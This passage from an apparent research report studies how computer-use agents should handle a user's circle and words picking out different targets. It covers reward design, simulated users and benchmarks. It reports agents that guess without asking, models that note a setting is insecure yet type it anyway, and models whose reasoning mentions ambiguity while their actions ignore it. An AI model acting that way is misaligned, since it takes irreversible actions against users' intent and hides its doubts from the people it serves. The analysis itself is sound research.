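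The agent can usually keep working while it waits for the user's answer. If the disputed deletion is one of twenty changes to a spreadsheet, the agent can first make the nineteen that don't depend on it. It can also calculate the total with and without the deletion, so that it can finish as soon as the user answers.

### Reporting the choice and undoing it

After acting on a disputed target, the agent should report which reading it chose. A report such as "I deleted the March hotel invoice from row 13. You had circled the April invoice, which I left in place" lets the user spot a mistake, whereas "Done" does not. Peng and colleagues recommend ending with a prompt such as "Page numbers added—accept or undo?", so that the option to undo appears with the report.

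Not every user will read the agent's report closely. Magentic-UI's participants ranged from one who went through all the code and screenshots to one who glanced at the results. Another noticed that the agent was taking ticket prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. The report should therefore start with the conflict between the user's pointing and words, then list the routine changes.

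The agent should also base its report on a fresh look at the spreadsheet, not on its memory of having clicked "delete". Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built TaskVM, a system in which a separate model checks new screenshots before the software marks a task as complete. The user can list what must change and what must stay the same. For the invoice, the agent could record that March should be deleted and April kept, and the check would fail if either was wrong. The check would not help if the agent had chosen the wrong row in the first place, because the record would contain the same mistake. Showing the record to the user gives them a chance to notice the mistake.

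Yang and colleagues divide actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. An agent can't undo a compensatable action but can make up for it, for example by sending a correction after an email with the wrong total. In a study of 37 people, users felt more able to recover from mistakes with their system, TaskVM, than with a chat interface and trusted it more, although the agent's actions and results were the same in both. That confidence is useful only if the recovery works, and Yang and colleagues stress that TaskVM can't roll back other companies' applications.

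Even undoing a deletion in a spreadsheet takes some care. If the agent deletes the March invoice in row 13, the April invoice moves up from row 14 to row 13. If the user then says "no, I meant the one I circled", an agent that deletes row 14 will remove a third expense. It should restore the March invoice first, then find the April invoice by its contents. The undo command may also reverse edits the user has made since the deletion. Before deleting a disputed row, the agent should therefore save a copy of the row and its position, so that it can put the invoice back without changing anything else.

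## Training agents to handle the conflict

A developer can write much of this behaviour into the software around the model. The model still has to detect the conflict, estimate which cue is more likely to be wrong and write a useful question, and training could improve all three. Researchers have trained models to follow marks and, separately, to ask clarifying questions. None of the studies below trained an agent on marks that contradict the user's words, so the conflict data and the reward described here are proposals.

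### Building conflicting examples

Real conflicts are probably rare, so a developer would have to construct most of the training examples. Spreadsheets and web pages are a good place to start because the software lists their elements with labels and positions.

1. Choose an element as the intended target and record that choice.
2. Write an instruction that describes the element, and draw a circle around it with the kind of scatter that real users' circles show.
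3. Change one side. Moving the circle to the next row imitates a slip of the hand, and swapping in the next row's month imitates a typing slip.
4. Keep the unchanged pair in the training set as well.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, did something similar with text. They had a language model rewrite precise requests as vague ones and kept the precise versions hidden as a record of what the user meant.

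In the expenses spreadsheet, the March hotel invoice is in row 13 and the April one is in row 14. A single item could have the variants in the table. The spreadsheet has an undo command unless the table says otherwise.

| Variant | Circle | Instruction | Recorded intention | Target response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Row 13 | "Delete the March hotel invoice" | Row 13 | Delete row 13 |
| Slip of the hand | Row 14 | The same | Row 13 | Preview row 13 and mention the mismatch |
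| Typing slip | Row 14 | The same | Row 14 | Preview row 13 and mention the mismatch |
| False belief that row 14 is a duplicate | Row 14 | The same | Neither | Preview row 13 and mention the mismatch |
| Permanent deletion | Row 14 | The same | Any of these | Ask: March, April or neither? |
| Destination | Row 14 | "Move the March hotel invoice below this" | Row 13 | Move row 13 without asking |
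| No match | Row 14 | "Delete the May hotel invoice" | An invoice on another sheet | Search the other sheets, then report |

The hand slip, the typing slip and the false belief all give the agent the same input, so they need the same response. Only the user's recorded intention differs, and the training label for the target has to come from that record. If the developer labelled the named item as the target in every conflict, the model would learn to follow the words. It would also score perfectly on any test labelled by the same rule, even if real users often typed the wrong month.

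When the labels record what users intended, the labels for this input contradict one another, and the model does best by matching their proportions. If 585 of 1,000 such items are labelled March and 415 are labelled April, training pushes the model's probability for row 13, the March row, towards 0.585. The developer can then work out the right response from that probability and how much harm a mistake would do.

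Those proportions have to come from observing people, not from editing examples. If a developer moves the circle in half the items and changes the month in the other half, the model will learn that the two slips are equally common, whether or not they are. A study could give participants a goal, such as removing the bill for a cancelled trip, let them find the row themselves, and afterwards ask which one they meant. Telling participants which row to circle would leave out the errors people make by misreading the table.

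The unchanged pairs, in which the pointing and words agree, keep the agent from learning to ask every time. They should use the same screens and wording as the conflicts, because if invoices appeared only in conflicts, the agent could learn to ask about every invoice. Some requests should say only "delete this", so that the agent has to use the circle to identify the target.

### One robot policy for words, clicks or both

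DeicticVLA shows that one robot model can learn to follow instructions given in words, by pointing, or both at once. Yanagida and colleagues started from π0, a pretrained robot model, and turned each recorded demonstration into three training examples. The first used only words, such as "pick up the green block on the left". The second combined a click with "pick up this block". The third gave the whole instruction through clicks, and its text always read "follow visual instruction". Separate software outlined the clicked object and tracked it as it moved.

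They compared four ways of showing the outlined object to the model.

- Draw a red box around it on the camera image.
- Fade everything else except the robot to grey.
- Supply the outline as a separate mask, added before the model's visual encoder (the part that turns an image into features).
- Supply the same mask, but add it after the visual encoder.

They also compared two 60,000-step training schedules. In the two-stage schedule, the robot learned from words alone for the first 30,000 steps and then from all three kinds of instruction. In the one-stage schedule, it learned from all three throughout.

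In simulation, the robot had 25 attempts at each task. Yanagida and colleagues measured the mark's contribution by removing it, keeping the words, and recording how far the success rate fell. The last three columns show that drop in percentage points for instructions that combined words and clicks.

| Way of showing the mark | Success in familiar layouts, two stages | Mark's contribution, objects rearranged, two stages | Same, one stage | Mark's contribution, eight identical bowls, two stages |
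|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red box | 95.6% | 29.2 | 0.9 | 16.0 |
| Fading | 95.0% | 26.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Mask before the encoder | 95.4% | 9.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Mask after the encoder | 94.1% | 29.2 | 7.2 | 0.9 |

All four methods did about equally well in familiar layouts. When the objects were rearranged, two-stage training improved the use of every kind of mark. When the bowls were identical, only the red box helped much, because robots trained with the other methods more often picked up the wrong bowl despite a valid mark.

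When words-only examples were dropped from the second stage of training, the robot's success rate on words-only instructions fell from 91–94% to 64–72%. A developer who trains a computer-use agent to interpret circles should therefore keep ordinary typed requests in the training data.

For the physical robot, Yanagida and colleagues added the mask after the encoder, partly because that leaves the camera image unaltered. They trained one policy on 360 demonstrations of three tasks: picking up a block, putting a block in a bowl, and sorting soft toys into baskets. When the instruction used positions or colours that were new to the robot, it succeeded in 12.5% to 26.7% of trials with words alone, depending on the task, and in 62.5% to 86.7% with words and a click.

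The gap between clicks and words was widest for toys from categories missing from the training data. With clicks, the robot put the toy in the right basket in 12 of 12 trials, whether or not the user added words. With words alone, it managed 2 of 12. With so few trials, the true success rate with clicks could still be below 80%. Joint training also explains part of the gap, since a robot trained only on words managed 4 of 12. Joint training hurt the use of words more clearly in the block tasks, where success on familiar instructions fell from 70.8% to 29.2% and from 80.0% to 40.0%. Yanagida and colleagues suspect that the second training stage contained too few words-only examples.

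The robot experiments never tested conflicting inputs. In the physical trials that combined words with clicks, the words were "this block", "this bowl" or "this into there", so they couldn't name a different object from the one the user had clicked. The robot learned to use a click when words were missing or hard to follow, and EgoPoint-Bench's fine-tuning taught models to use a pointing hand in the same way. We can't predict from either result what a model would do if the user clicked a red block and said "pick up the green one".

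### Why models learn to guess

By default, models differ widely in how often they ask the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that in 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These models are no longer current, but the spread suggests that how often a model asks depends on how its developer trains it.

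Agents probably guess partly because of how people rate answers. *Learning to Clarify* observes that models tuned on human feedback often hedge too much or guess what the user wants instead of asking. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this happens because raters see only the next reply. A complete answer that assumes one meaning looks better than a question, which hasn't accomplished anything yet. A rater comparing "I've deleted the March invoice" with "March or April?" has the same problem, since nothing on the screen shows that the user wanted the April invoice deleted.

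Their remedy is to rate each reply by what happens next.

1. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer to an ambiguous question.
2. Simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, reply to every clarifying question.
3. The model answers each user, and the score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted.
4. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, so a question has to earn its place.
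5. The model trains on pairs of higher-scoring and lower-scoring replies.

Zhang, Knox and Choi compared the new ratings with those from a standard reward model, which judges only the next reply. For models that always asked, the new ratings raised the final answers' F1 score, a measure of overlap with the answers users wanted, by 4.4 to 5.6 points across three base models. Learning when to ask proved harder. A version that could choose between asking and answering agreed 53.7% of the time with human judgements of which questions were ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for random choices that asked at the same rate.

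*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model's replies for their effect on later turns. A simulated user and the model continue the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply, and the reply's reward is the average reward of those continuations. That reward adds a score for completing the task to an AI judge's score for how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

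That reward suits joint writing better than deleting invoices. The judge rewards interaction whether or not the user needed it, and the length penalty is tiny for a five-word question, even though it interrupts the user as much as a longer one.

### Screen agents that ask for help

In *InquireMobile*, Ai, Bu and colleagues (2025) trained a small phone agent that could click, type, swipe or use a "call user" action. People explored apps on real phones and collected about 80,000 screenshots. Annotators picked out 975 in which an agent should consult the user, for example before a payment or a file deletion, or when the request was unclear. Another 3,000 examples came from ordinary tasks that needed no help from the user.

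The agent first learned to imitate the annotated responses. It then trained by reinforcement learning, trying different actions and learning from a reward that had three parts.

R = format + action type + action details

The format part was 1 for a well-formed response and −1 otherwise. The type part was 1 if the agent chose the annotated kind of action. The details part was 1 for a click inside the right element. For a question, it was between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the wording matched the annotator's.

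| Training | Correct questions at the right time | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Imitation only | 27.9% | 2.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Both | 52.6% | 7.9% |

An agent trained only by imitation often asked for confirmation it didn't need, while one trained only by reinforcement learning seldom asked correctly. Using both methods worked best, but the agent still completed fewer than one task in twelve, often because it clicked in the wrong place or opened the wrong app.

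This reward would be unsafe when a user's pointing and words disagree about which invoice to delete. Suppose the annotated action is a click on row 13. An agent that clicks row 14 gets 1 for format, 1 for type and 0 for details, a total of 2. An agent that asks the user gets only the 1 for format, because a question is the wrong type of action. The reward therefore favours deleting the wrong invoice over asking an unnecessary question.

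*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (vivo AI Lab, 2026) describes a phone agent with separate actions for clarifying a request and for calling the user. The model learns from examples when to use them, and is then trained with reinforcement learning on hundreds of real phones. Failed attempts go back into the training data, sometimes after a stronger model or a person has corrected the one wrong step. A developer could treat wrong-target actions the same way, for example by replacing a mistaken deletion with a preview or a question.

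Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, studied a problem closer to the spreadsheet one. Their model answers questions about financial tables, and some questions leave out a detail, such as whether the user wants the 2018 or the 2019 figure. They added two components to the reward for a correct answer.

- A bonus for when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question. It loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one, or for asking about a clear one.
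- A score for what to ask. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the question earns more the more that reply helped.

| Training | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | F1 score of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Imitation only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
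| Full reward | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Without the bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Without the score for content | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |

With only a prompt, the model asked for clarification more often when questions were clear than when they were ambiguous. The bonus taught it when to ask, and the other score made its questions more useful. In one example, asking "Could you provide more context?" led to a wrong total, while asking "Which period are you asking about?" led to the right figure.

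The trained model still questioned one clear request in four, which would be tiresome in everyday use. With a different base model, the same method reduced the share of clear requests questioned to 3.1% while still catching 81.3% of the ambiguous questions. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Other researchers also reward questions for their content. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which covers questions about images, penalises a model for repeating the user's words and rewards it for asking clarifying questions like the ones people wrote. *Asking What Matters* rewards questions that are relevant to the task and that users can answer. A question about the circled invoice should pass both tests if it names the two months.

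### Pricing questions and mistakes

Software can check that row 13 was deleted, but not whether the user wanted that. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that rewards based on such checks are incomplete when the goal is ambiguous. If each training item records what the user intended, the reward can also depend on whether the agent did what the user wanted, and it can penalize each way of wasting the user's time.

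R = −(C × w + Q × n + V × p + U × d)

Here w is the number of wrong-target actions that the user doesn't stop, n is the number of questions, and p is the number of previews. d is 1 if the agent fails to do something the user wanted. C, Q, V and U are the penalty weights. Without U, the agent could get the best possible reward by doing nothing.

If we ignore previews, asking is better under the cost rule whenever the chance of error is above Q / C. The table uses the earlier illustrative figures for a permanent deletion, where a mistake loses the user 600 seconds.

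| Price of a question | Agent asks above this chance of error | Adjacent rows, only the month differs (41.5%) | Detailed description (1.2%) | Circle and words agree (0.14%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.08% | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| 8 seconds | 1.3% | Ask | Act | Act |
| 300 seconds | 50% | Act | Act | Act |

If the training penalty for a question is half a second, the agent asks even when the circle and the sentence agree. If it is 300 seconds, the agent never asks, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time, so asking never lowers the expected penalty. The same can happen with a much smaller question penalty. If every mistake carries a 15-second penalty, the figure for an edit that can be undone, an 8-second penalty for asking is more than half the penalty for a mistake, and the agent will delete rows permanently without asking.

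Users' answers can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember their users' preferences, derives a threshold for asking that equals the burden of a question relative to the harm of a mistake, plus the error rate of the answers. If 5% of answers were wrong, the threshold for permanent deletion would rise from 1.3% to 6.3%.

A single fixed penalty for mistakes doesn't suit both an edit that can be undone and a permanent deletion. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model that receives numerical penalties as part of its input and changes how readily it asks. It also adjusted to penalty values not used in training. A computer-use agent's software could likewise specify the penalty for a mistake on each action.

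Even well-chosen reward values can lose their effect in the training algorithm. The phone agent, the table reader and Sun and colleagues' agents all learned through group relative policy optimisation. This method generates several attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose that four of five attempts delete row 13 permanently and one asks. If the simulated user meant row 13, the rewards are 0 for deleting and −8 for asking. After the division, each deletion scores +0.5 and the question scores −2. If the user meant row 14, the rewards are −600 and −8, but the scores only change sign, to −0.5 and +2. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between losing 8 seconds and losing 600. Since 58.5% of these users meant row 13, the agent would learn to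 delete without asking, even though asking loses far less time on average.

Drawing a new intention for each attempt would put both outcomes in the same group and preserve the difference in penalty. Leaving out the division would also preserve that difference. Sun and colleagues also limit each total reward to between 0 and 1 before comparing attempts. This works with their small penalties but would erase a large penalty for deleting the wrong row.

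Training can also fail to teach an agent to ask if the agent rarely asks to begin with. If it asks in 2% of attempts, about 90% of groups of five attempts contain no question, so the algorithm can't compare asking with not asking. The agent therefore needs some examples of good questions first, or a bonus like Li and colleagues' to reinforce the few it does ask.

During training, Sun and colleagues penalized an agent 0.1 for a question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one that made the user do extra work, and gave it a small bonus when every question was easy. On a coding task, the share of sessions that demanded little effort from the user rose from 43.7% before training to 75.6% after it. When they left out these penalties but kept the other rewards, the share fell to 37.8%, while accuracy on the task hardly changed.

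### Simulated users and real ones

Reinforcement learning needs far more answers to the agent's questions than people could supply, so another language model usually plays the user. If that model misstates what the user wants, the agent learns that asking questions doesn't help. When Li and colleagues replaced their simulator, GPT-4o, with a much smaller model, the trained agent asked for clarification on 46.2% of ambiguous questions, down from 87.3%. In a check of eight cases, the small simulator's answer matched the user's intention only once.

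Capable simulators have the opposite fault of being too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people doing the same tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and varied less than the people, showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and made the agents look more successful than they were. They also gave more positive feedback, so a simulator that also rates the agent may approve a confident guess that a person would mark down. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) likewise describes role-playing models as poor substitutes for people because they are predictable and well organised.

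Simulated users that are too consistent would be particularly harmful here. A simulator told "you want row 14" will answer "April" every time, even to a badly worded question. The agent would never train with a user who thinks row 14 is the March invoice and says yes to "Delete the March hotel invoice?" To simulate this user, the developer could give the simulator a false description of the table and let it correct its belief only if the agent reveals what row 14 contains. Other simulated users should answer without reading, change their minds or not reply at all. Pointing errors should also vary, because if simulated circles always land exactly one row too low, the agent may learn to shift every disputed circle up by one.

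Training the user simulator on real conversations seems to help. *MIMESIS* (2026) did this and added 13 patterns of realistic user behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user, and this held for all nine unfamiliar user models they were tested with. But those nine were also simulations. For conflicts between pointing and words, a developer would still need recordings of real people circling one thing and naming another, and their own accounts of what they had meant.

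## Testing agents on the conflict

A developer who trains an agent on these conflicts needs to test whether the training worked. None of the benchmarks below gives an agent a mark and a sentence that pick out different items, but they cover related problems, such as requests that fit several items, leave out details or contradict themselves. Their results show that agents rarely ask the user and can still score well.

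### Requests that fit several items

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this conflict. It combines computer tasks with first-person video, as if the user were wearing smart glasses. The agent receives eight seconds of footage at each step and operates local copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. In 28 of the 200 main tasks, the request fits more than one thing in view. For example, one user asks for the candy right next to a blue bag of Airheads, which has a different brand on each side. The agent can ask a question at any step, and its first question gets a prepared reply that identifies the item the user means.

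| Model | Success when text spelled out the target | Success with video and the ambiguous request | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 100% | 82.1% | 1 of 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 75.0% | 1 of 28 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 96.4% | 71.4% | 1 of 28 |
| qwen3.5-27b | 92.9% | 57.1% | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 50.0% | 0 of 28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.9% | 39.3% | 0 of 28 |

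The six models asked a question in 3 of 168 runs, and all three runs succeeded. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 78 successes among 112 runs by Terra, Gemini, Doubao and DeepSeek. In 69 of them, the agent guessed, choosing an item while at least two interpretations were still open and called for different choices. In three, the agent had received a reply. In another three, the evidence settled which interpretation was right without a reply, and in the last three the reviewers couldn't tell.

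The benchmark scores only the final state of the website, and by that measure these four models succeeded in 70% of runs. Only 6 of the 112 runs (about 5%) succeeded after the model had clearly established what the user was referring to. In the candy task, all four models put the same brand in the cart and passed, but only Terra first asked which side the user meant.

Agents asked more often in a separate set of 93 longer tasks, which combined ambiguous requests with changes of mind and new evidence in the video. Of the 68 tasks with an ambiguous reference, Gemini got a reply in 26 and DeepSeek in 9. In one task, the user wanted a spare of a kitchen tool and the next two ingredients for a salad. Both agents chose suitable ingredients, but DeepSeek added a cutting board without asking which tool the user meant. Gemini asked, learned that it was the scale behind the cutting board, and added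 a scale. The two sets differ in too many ways to tell why agents asked more often in the longer tasks.

### Which item a model picks when it guesses

If every ambiguous request had fitted exactly two items, random guessing would have succeeded about half the time, not 70%. Perhaps the task writers and the models tended to choose the same prominent items.

Models do tend to favor the most prominent item. *RACQUET* (Testoni, Plank and Fernández, 2024) has 740 questions about images in which several things fit the description, such as "What color is the bus?" for a picture of three buses. The paper analyzes three models' answers to the 500 questions about ordinary photographs. When an answer described only one item, that item was the largest or most central one 76% to 78% of the time, compared with 45% to 52% for random choices. An agent with this habit would score well on any test where the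 intended target is usually the prominent one.

Four people also answered 25 of the questions. They acknowledged the ambiguity in 91% of their replies, about half the time by asking a clarifying question and half by describing several items. The best model, GPT-4o, acknowledged it in 43.3% of its replies, always by describing several items, which wouldn't work if the user had asked it to delete something.

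When Testoni and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o mentioned more than one possible item in 69% of its responses. But none of the three models they tested this way acknowledged the ambiguity in more than 16.1% of its final answers. Testers therefore have to score what an agent does, because it may mention a conflict in its reasoning and then act as if there were none.

### Requests with missing details

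Newer chat models ask for missing information more readily. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 500 text-only requests, each lacking crucial information. Each reply started with 10 points and lost 4 if its questions missed the most important gap. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%. Four of the newest at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%.

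These scores don't show whether a model asks at the right times. Every request in the set lacks something, so a model that questioned everything would score well. Scores can also depend on the prompt. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit.

*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on 240 tasks in 25 apps, with instructions at four levels of clarity. The clearest instructions list every step, while the vaguest leave out the main object ("Order a hamburger meal"). Each hidden preference differs from the app's default, so an agent can't succeed by accepting the defaults. A simulated user knows the preferences and answers questions about them.

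AutoGLM, which could not ask the user questions, completed 65.2% of tasks with the clearest instructions and none with the vaguest. Fairy, an agent built on GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash that could ask, completed 26.2% of tasks at the second-vaguest level. When Sun and colleagues reran the tasks it had completed, this time without letting it ask questions, Fairy completed none of them. This is largely because the tests included hidden preferences to make guessing fail.

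Agents that could ask questions still recovered few of the missing details. Fairy recovered 17.7% on average, and an agent based on Qwen3-VL recovered 2.4%. All these agents used small or older models, so the rates are weak evidence of how current ones perform.

AmbiBench also counts a question as invalid in four cases:

- The user has already given the answer.
- The agent should decide the matter itself.
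- The agent asks for a choice without offering any options.
- The question concerns a trivial step, such as whether to click a confirm button.

These rules are sensible for missing details but would give the wrong result in a conflict. In the expenses spreadsheet, "March or April?" would be an invalid question under the first rule, because the user has already said "March". The simulated user would also refuse to answer, since it is told to leave decisions to the agent when a request is complete. A test of conflicts needs to count a question as valid if the user's pointing gives a reason to doubt the words.

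### Requests that contradict themselves

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) introduced BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 desktop tasks in which simply carrying out the request causes trouble. Thirty of the tasks are ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often chose one by name without reading them, which deleted every file. Across nine models, agents decided to proceed in 74.0% of the ambiguous tasks and completed the unwanted action in 42.6%.

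Another thirty tasks contain contradictory or impossible goals, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone permission to read and change them. The nine models went ahead in 87.4% of these. In one run, o4-mini wrote that the setting was insecure and suggested a safer one, but typed the insecure one anyway. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a request was unrealistic but continued because the user had asked for it.

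Instructing the agents to pause and reflect before every step lowered Claude Opus 4's rate over all 90 tasks from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. The other models improved less. Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so the percentages don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

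### The same task several times

An agent that handles a conflict correctly once may not do so again. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks. They then rewrote the instructions to spell out what the scoring program would check. In a third version, when an agent failed, a simulated user explained what had gone wrong, and the agent could retry up to five times.

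| Model | Original: average success | Original: success in all three runs | Clarified: success in all three | Feedback and retries: success in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 38.2% | 63.4% |

Clearer instructions made every model more consistent. Part of the gain in the last column came from the extra attempts, since retries without an explanation raised GPT-5's figure to 55.7%. An agent can't retry after permanently deleting the wrong invoice, so the columns without retries are a better guide for deletions.

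GPT-5 succeeded on 57.6% of its attempts. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded three times in a row on about 19% of them (0.576 cubed). It did so on 45.4%, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Making word choice deterministic helped two small models and hurt a third. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the share of tasks that Claude completed consistently from 61.2% to 55.7%.

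These benchmarks vary how much the user has said, how the agent can respond, or how many attempts it gets, but none varies whether the user's pointing or words are right when the two disagree. They therefore can't tell apart an agent that weighs both cues and one that always follows the words.

### What the missing test should vary

A direct test would start with ordinary files, such as the spreadsheet of travel expenses, and vary five things independently.

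| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| The item the user wants | Named item, pointed-at item or neither |
| Distance between the two items | Adjacent rows or ten rows apart |
| Detail of the wording | Only the month differs, or a full description |
| Pointing cue | Resting cursor, highlight or circle |
| Action | Edit that can be undone or permanent deletion |

Crossing them gives 72 combinations, but the agent receives only 24 different kinds of input, because it can't see which item the user wants.

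When scoring the results, the tester should weight each of the three intentions by how often it occurs among real users who produce that kind of input. If the intentions count equally, an agent that acts on a guess can be right at most a third of the time, even when a full description makes one row almost certain, so the score would reward asking about everything. The unweighted results still show which cue an agent follows.

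Hiding the intention also saves work, because the tester can run the agent only once up to the point where it asks, shows a preview or acts. If it acts, the tester can score that action against all three intentions. If it asks, the tester continues the run three times, each time with a user who wants something different.

Each conflict needs matched cases without one, using the same file and similar wording.

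- The circle and the words both indicate the March invoice. The agent should rarely ask.
- The user types the full request and draws nothing, or circles a row and types "delete this". If the agent fails here, it can't read one of the cues, and its errors on conflicts may have nothing to do with weighing them.
- The user circles the April row as a destination for the March invoice. An agent that reports a conflict has misread the mark.

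Other features should vary at random. The pointed-at item should be above the named item as often as below it, and neither should usually be the larger or more central one. The screenshot should come before the request in half the cases, because the order can change whether a model follows the pointing or the words. The test should also include photographs, file lists and web pages, since an agent might do well on spreadsheets only because their software supplies exact row positions.

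### Constructed conflicts and natural slips

Conflicts built the same way as the training examples can provide enough cases of every combination, and their correct targets are certain. But they can't show how often each mistake occurs in real use, and their circles may be neater or more regular than real ones.

A tester can collect natural slips with the kind of study suggested for training data, in which people receive a goal that the agent doesn't know and find the row themselves. The goal's description shouldn't mention the month, because participants could then copy it and would make fewer mistakes.

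This is slow. If one request in 200 contains a conflict, as in the earlier illustration, 200 people making 100 requests each would produce about 100 conflicts. If the words were right in 58 of those, the true share could plausibly be from 48% to 67%, so even this study might not establish which cue is usually right. Smaller rows or a time limit would produce more slips, but they could also change the mix of pointing and wording errors, since people in a hurry may misdraw circles more often than they misremember months.

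Unlike constructed conflicts, the recordings would also show how often people point at and name the same wrong item. An agent can't detect this mistake by comparing the two cues, so its frequency limits how accurate the agent can be without asking about everything.

Natural slips and constructed conflicts work best together. Testers can construct enough conflicts of each kind to measure how often an agent errs, then weight the results by how often each kind occurs among natural slips. They can also match each natural conflict with a constructed one that has the same distance, wording and cue. If an agent makes far more errors on the natural ones, the constructed cases are missing something, such as a loop that the user started on one row and finished on another.

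### Four measures

- Wrong-target actions: the share of cases in which the agent changes something other than the intended target and the user doesn't stop it. Deleting both invoices counts if the user wanted only one deleted.
- Needed questions not asked: of the cases in which the best policy would ask, the share in which the agent doesn't.
- Needless questions: of the cases in which the best policy would act or show a preview, the share in which the agent asks.
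- Extra cost: the user's average lost time with the agent, minus the average with the best policy.

The best policy is the one with the lowest expected loss given the same evidence as the agent. Because that evidence doesn't establish what the user intended, even the best policy sometimes chooses the wrong target, so a test shouldn't penalize an agent for a reasonable decision that turns out badly.

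The table shows how simple policies score on these measures, using the earlier illustrative probabilities and penalties for permanent deletions. It assumes four equally common cases: adjacent rows, rows ten apart, a detailed description, and a circle and sentence that agree. The best policy asks in the first case, previews in the next two and acts in the last.

| Policy | Wrong-target actions | Needed questions not asked | Needless questions | Extra cost per request |
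|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the words | 34.9% | 100% | 0% | 205 seconds |
| Follow the pointing | 40.2% | 100% | 0% | 237 seconds |
| Choose the likelier item, never ask | 11.6% | 100% | 0% | 65 seconds |
| Always ask | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4 seconds |
| Best policy | 0.15% | 0% | 0% | 0 seconds |

Any single measure can be misleading. Always asking leads to the fewest wrong-target actions, but it interrupts the user every time. The policy that chooses the likelier item estimates the target as well as the best policy does, but it loses over a minute per request because it never checks. The extra time per request combines the other measures, but it depends on assumed times, so a tester should report all four measures and recalculate the extra time under other assumptions.

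The wording of a question also matters. Chen and colleagues gave the agent the same reply whatever it asked, so they measured only whether it asked. A tester can test the wording too by reusing the simulated user proposed for training, who holds a false belief about the table until a question corrects it.

Language models don't always play such a part consistently. *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users who sometimes had to hold back details at the start. A separate model checked each reply before the agent received it, looking for faults such as invented details or giving in to the agent's suggestions. With one model playing the user, this raised the share of conversations with no faulty replies from 89.4% to 97.7%. The remaining 2.3% could still matter, because about 10 of 435 conversations would contain a faulty reply, while an agent with a 5% error rate would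 make about 22 mistakes. A person should therefore read every conversation in which the agent asked and still chose the wrong target.

### How many cases and how many runs

To compare two error rates, p₁ and p₂, a tester can use a standard formula to calculate how many cases each agent needs, where p̄ is their average.

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

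Telling a 5% error rate from a 10% one takes about 435 cases per agent. Telling 10% from 30% takes about 62, and telling 5% from 6% takes about 8,200. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the agents are equally good.

By this standard, the 28 ambiguous tasks in EgoUseBench are enough to show that agents hardly ever ask, but not to rank agents that perform similarly. For example, Gemini succeeded on 21 of the 28, which is consistent with a true success rate between about 57% and 87%.

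The 435 conflicts are spread over 24 kinds of input, so each kind has about 18 cases. That is too few to compare agents on a single kind, such as highlights ten rows away with a full description. The test can still show broader patterns, because about half of the cases involve adjacent rows and half involve distant ones.

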